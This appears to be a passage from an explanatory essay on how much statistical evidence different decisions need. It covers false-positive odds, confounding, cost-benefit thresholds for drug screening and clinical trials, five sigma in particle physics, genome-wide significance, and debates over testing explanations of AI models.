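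The multiplier of 16 is an average over all results that pass the threshold, including those that barely pass. If a real effect typically lies 2.8 standard errors from zero, a *p*-value of exactly 0.05 multiplies the odds by only about 2.4, while one of 0.0001 multiplies them by about 530. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model severely understates how much evidence studies can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the equations work with any threshold. That is true, but entering 0.05 for a result of 0.0001 discards most of the evidence.

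### What a shared confounder does to the calculation

The figure of 94% is based on false candidates passing the second test only by chance. Suppose 20 of the 50 false candidates tend to occur with deep soil, which also produces good harvests in the new data. These pass as often as real causes do, 80% of the time. The test then passes 40 real causes, 16 candidates that merely accompany deep soil, and 1.5 false candidates that pass by chance, so only 70% of the candidates that pass are real.

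Repeating the test on more farms hardly helps, because it removes the remaining flukes but can't raise the share of real causes above 50/70, or 71%. Ioannidis's formula for bias gives the same limit. If *u* is the share of would-be negative results that bias turns into findings, the probability that a finding is true can't exceed *R*/(*R* + *u*), even with perfect power and no chance errors. Here that is 1/1.4, or 71%.

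If moisture merely accompanies deep soil, the moisture candidate would pass only 5% of the time in an experiment that waters plots at random. Before multiplying by 16, the researcher should therefore check whether the new test would fail a candidate that was false for the most plausible reason.

### When a candidate is worth following up

A candidate is worth testing if

*p* · *B* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that it is true, *B* is the benefit of finding out that a true candidate is true, and *C* is the cost of the test. If the test misses a fifth of true candidates, *B* shrinks by a fifth.

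Suppose testing a compound costs $20 and an active one is worth $5,000 to the project. Testing then pays whenever *p* is above 20/5,000, or 0.4%. According to *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* (2026), randomly chosen compounds probably have a hit rate of 0.1% or lower against a typical protein, so testing them would return at most $5 for every $20 spent. *CACHE Challenge #1* (2024) reports a hit rate of about 3.4% for compounds chosen by simulating how they fit into a protein. At that rate, each $20 test has an expected return of $170, although more than 96% of the candidates fail.

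A clinical trial needs much better odds. The median cost of a pivotal trial, the kind that supports a drug's approval, is about $19 million according to *From Signal to Certainty* (2026), but *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* (2024) found median estimates as high as $200 million. If a successful drug is worth $400 million, the chance of success needed to break even is about 5% at the lower cost and 50% at the higher one.

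Smaller trials raise the probability before anyone pays for the large one. *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals* (2023) estimates that each approved product takes about 8.5 trials in phase 1, 5.1 in phase 2 and 1.8 in phase 3. This implies that about 12% of candidates entering phase 1 win approval, compared with 56% of those entering phase 3. A $200 million trial would be a bad investment for the first group (0.12 × $400 million = $48 million) and a reasonable one for the second ($224 million). These sums leave out the risks to participating patients, which also belong in *C*.

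The calculation changes when someone wants to act on a finding rather than test it. A test costs the same whatever the result, but acting does harm only if the finding is false. Djulbegovic and Hozo (2007), in *When Should Potentially False Research Findings Be Considered Acceptable?*, weigh the benefit *B* of acting on a true finding against the harm *H* of acting on a false one. Acting is better if *p* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *H*, which means

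*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Djulbegovic and Hozo use the example of a trial that added chemotherapy to radiotherapy for cancer of the oesophagus. The trial stopped early, when 88% of patients on radiotherapy alone had died, compared with 59% of those on both treatments. Treatment itself had killed 2% of the second group. They subtract these deaths from the gain and get a ratio of benefit to harm of (88 − 59 − 2)/2 = 13.5, so doctors should accept the finding if its probability is above 7%. In a worst case, where the treatment kills 12%, the ratio is 1.4 and the threshold is 41%. They put the probability that the combination is better at 95% in the first case and 80% in the second. Both probabilities are above their thresholds, although in the worst case the uncertainty ranges of the probability and the threshold overlap.

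Doctors can also harm patients by acting too soon. Tens of thousands of women with breast cancer received stem cell transplants, a toxic and expensive treatment, based on early trials. Randomised trials later found that the transplants were no better than conventional chemotherapy and did more harm.

Suppose irrigation equipment would bring a farmer a net gain of 10,000 euros if watering raises yields and a loss of 30,000 if it doesn't. The farmer should buy it only if the probability that watering raises yields is above 30/40, or 75%. A finding that is 94% likely to be true would justify buying. If a shared confounder keeps the probability at 71% however many similar datasets agree, the farmer should wait for an irrigation trial.

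### Why different sciences set different thresholds

Particle physicists claim a discovery only when chance alone would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries, a threshold called five sigma. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the convention to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential "bumps" a year in its graphs. At that rate, chance would produce about three false particles a year at four sigma (1 in 32,000), but only one every 35 years at five sigma.

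How much harm an error would do also matters. A false discovery of a particle could redirect the whole field's work. To rule a particle out, physicists accept 95% confidence, because more data can correct a mistaken exclusion without much harm. They usually apply the five-sigma threshold for discovery before correcting for the number of places searched, but Grosso and colleagues recommend applying it afterward. For the Higgs boson, this correction lowered one experiment's result from 5.9 to 5.1 sigma.

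Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, argues against using one threshold for all discoveries. He suggests three sigma for a process that established theory predicts and more than eight for faster-than-light neutrinos. In effect, he asks for more evidence when the prior odds are lower. He also points out that a strict threshold helps little against systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated detector. If such errors dominate a measurement and are twice as large as physicists estimated, a five-sigma result is really 2.5 sigma, and its *p*-value is about 20,000 times larger than they thought.

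Geneticists who scan the whole genome use a threshold of 5 in 100 million. *The Architecture of Risk for Type 2 Diabetes* (2014) gives the arithmetic, which is 0.05 divided by about a million independent tests. The threshold made findings much more reliable, but Chen, Boehnke and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS*, show that it also hides many real ones. They reanalysed earlier studies and used much larger later ones as the truth:

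| Study | Strict threshold | False discovery rate of 5% | Share of additional regions that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, about 134,000 people | 157 real, 0 false | 351 real, 2 false | 99% |
| LDL cholesterol, about 20,000 people | 14 real, 0 false | 16 real, 3 false | 40% |

The later studies included the people from the earlier ones, which may make the earlier results look better than they were. In simulations, where Chen and colleagues knew which regions were real, about 85% of the additional height regions were. By the rule above, following up the additional cholesterol regions makes sense only if a real one is worth more than 2.5 times the cost of a test, while a real height region needs to be worth only slightly more than that cost. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend the strict threshold before building an animal model for each region, and a looser one for cheap analyses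 of many genes together.

According to *Gene expression in large pedigrees* (2016), studies of gene expression, which measure how active genes are, adopted the false discovery rate because early studies had too little power for a correction as strict as Bonferroni. Those studies were expensive and sometimes had only 30 participants. A typical limit on the rate is 5%, which is reasonable for choosing genes to study further. But the estimated rate can be too low, and Lai (2017) warns in *A statistical method for the conservative adjustment of false discovery rate (q-value)* that laboratories then find more false leads than they planned for.

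Drug screeners tolerate far more errors. *Exploring Chemical Spaces in the Billion Range* (2024) describes a comparison in which 12.9% of the compounds chosen by computer were active, compared with 0.55% when a laboratory screened the same collection in bulk. About 87% of the computer's choices were wrong, but the hit rate was still 23 times higher than in the bulk screen.

### The cost of missed discoveries

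Researchers can easily set the threshold too high, because testing usually exposes a false candidate but nothing shows them when they have discarded a true one. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (2009) criticises people who worry only about false alarms, because a study that wrongly finds no risk can lead officials to do nothing about a real one.

*Impact of redefining statistical significance on P-hacking and false positive rates* (2024) discusses models in which stricter significance thresholds reduce the number of breakthroughs in journals. It suggests that a looser threshold may be justified when a question is urgent for society. This makes sense for deciding what to test next, but urgency can also lead people to act on a false answer, so it doesn't always justify a looser threshold for acting.

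A researcher can estimate the number of missed discoveries by testing a random sample of the rejected candidates. If 3 of 100 sampled features turn out to be real, about 300 of all 10,000 rejected features probably are, though with only three real features in the sample, the true number could easily be half or twice that.

### Strict testing and free exploration

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that we have good reason to accept a claim only if it has passed a severe test, one it would probably have failed if it were false. *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (Mayo, 2025) applies this to explanations of AI decisions. A company that searches through enough personal characteristics can find a respectable correlation to justify almost any decision, even one that actually depended on race. Since the search would have produced an explanation anyway, finding one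 is poor evidence that it is correct.

In *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Zednik and Boelsen (2020) defend using explanations before anyone has tested them in this way. They imagine a network that predicts type 2 diabetes, and software that looks for changes to a patient's record that would lower the predicted risk. The software might find that weight loss combined with the absence of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing, would lower it. Scientists could then investigate whether excess weight causes diabetes only in people who also have apnoea. Zednik and Boelsen accept that such causal inferences are insecure, because the network may be wrong about patients, but they think a starting point for research doesn't need to be secure.

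These positions are mostly compatible. Mayo's requirement applies to claims, while Zednik and Boelsen defend a way to choose what to investigate. Mayo also accepts some searches through data, such as looking for a criminal's DNA in a database, because the matching procedure is reliable. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) take a middle position. They argue that explanations of a network can help scientists understand the world, as long as scientists make them testable.

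But exploration also needs testing. Anyone who spends a budget on a network's candidates assumes they are better than candidates chosen another way. A severe test, such as the comparison between high-scoring compounds with and without the antibiotic fragment, can check that assumption. If an exploratory method does no better than random choice, it wastes money even if nobody mistakes its suggestions for facts.

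Grosso and colleagues propose a similar division of labour for physics. A neural network would only screen collider data for anomalies. Physicists would then specify the signal they expect, look for it in independent data and require the usual five sigma.

The limits in this table follow from the examples above, and a researcher with different costs should recalculate them.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Error it can bear |
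|---|---|---|
| Choosing compounds for a cheap assay | A better hit rate than compounds chosen without the finding | More than 95% of candidates can be false |
| Choosing patterns for a field trial | A comparison with random networks, a search for shortcuts and a test on held-out fields | Half or more can be false if a trial costs little compared with a useful result |
| Building an animal model for one gene | A strict threshold, preferably with replication in other people | A few percent |
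| Starting a large clinical trial | Laboratory results and smaller trials | About half can fail, if a success is worth twice the cost |
| Buying irrigation equipment | Randomised trials on similar farms | At most a 25% chance that watering doesn't work |
| Diagnosing patients | A prospective test at several clinics and a comparison with existing tests | Few enough wrong diagnoses that the benefit to patients outweighs the harm |
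| Announcing a new particle or physical law | Five sigma after correcting for the search, checks for systematic errors and, ideally, a second experiment | About 1 chance in 3.5 million of so strong a signal from noise alone |
| Stating a theorem | A proof | None |
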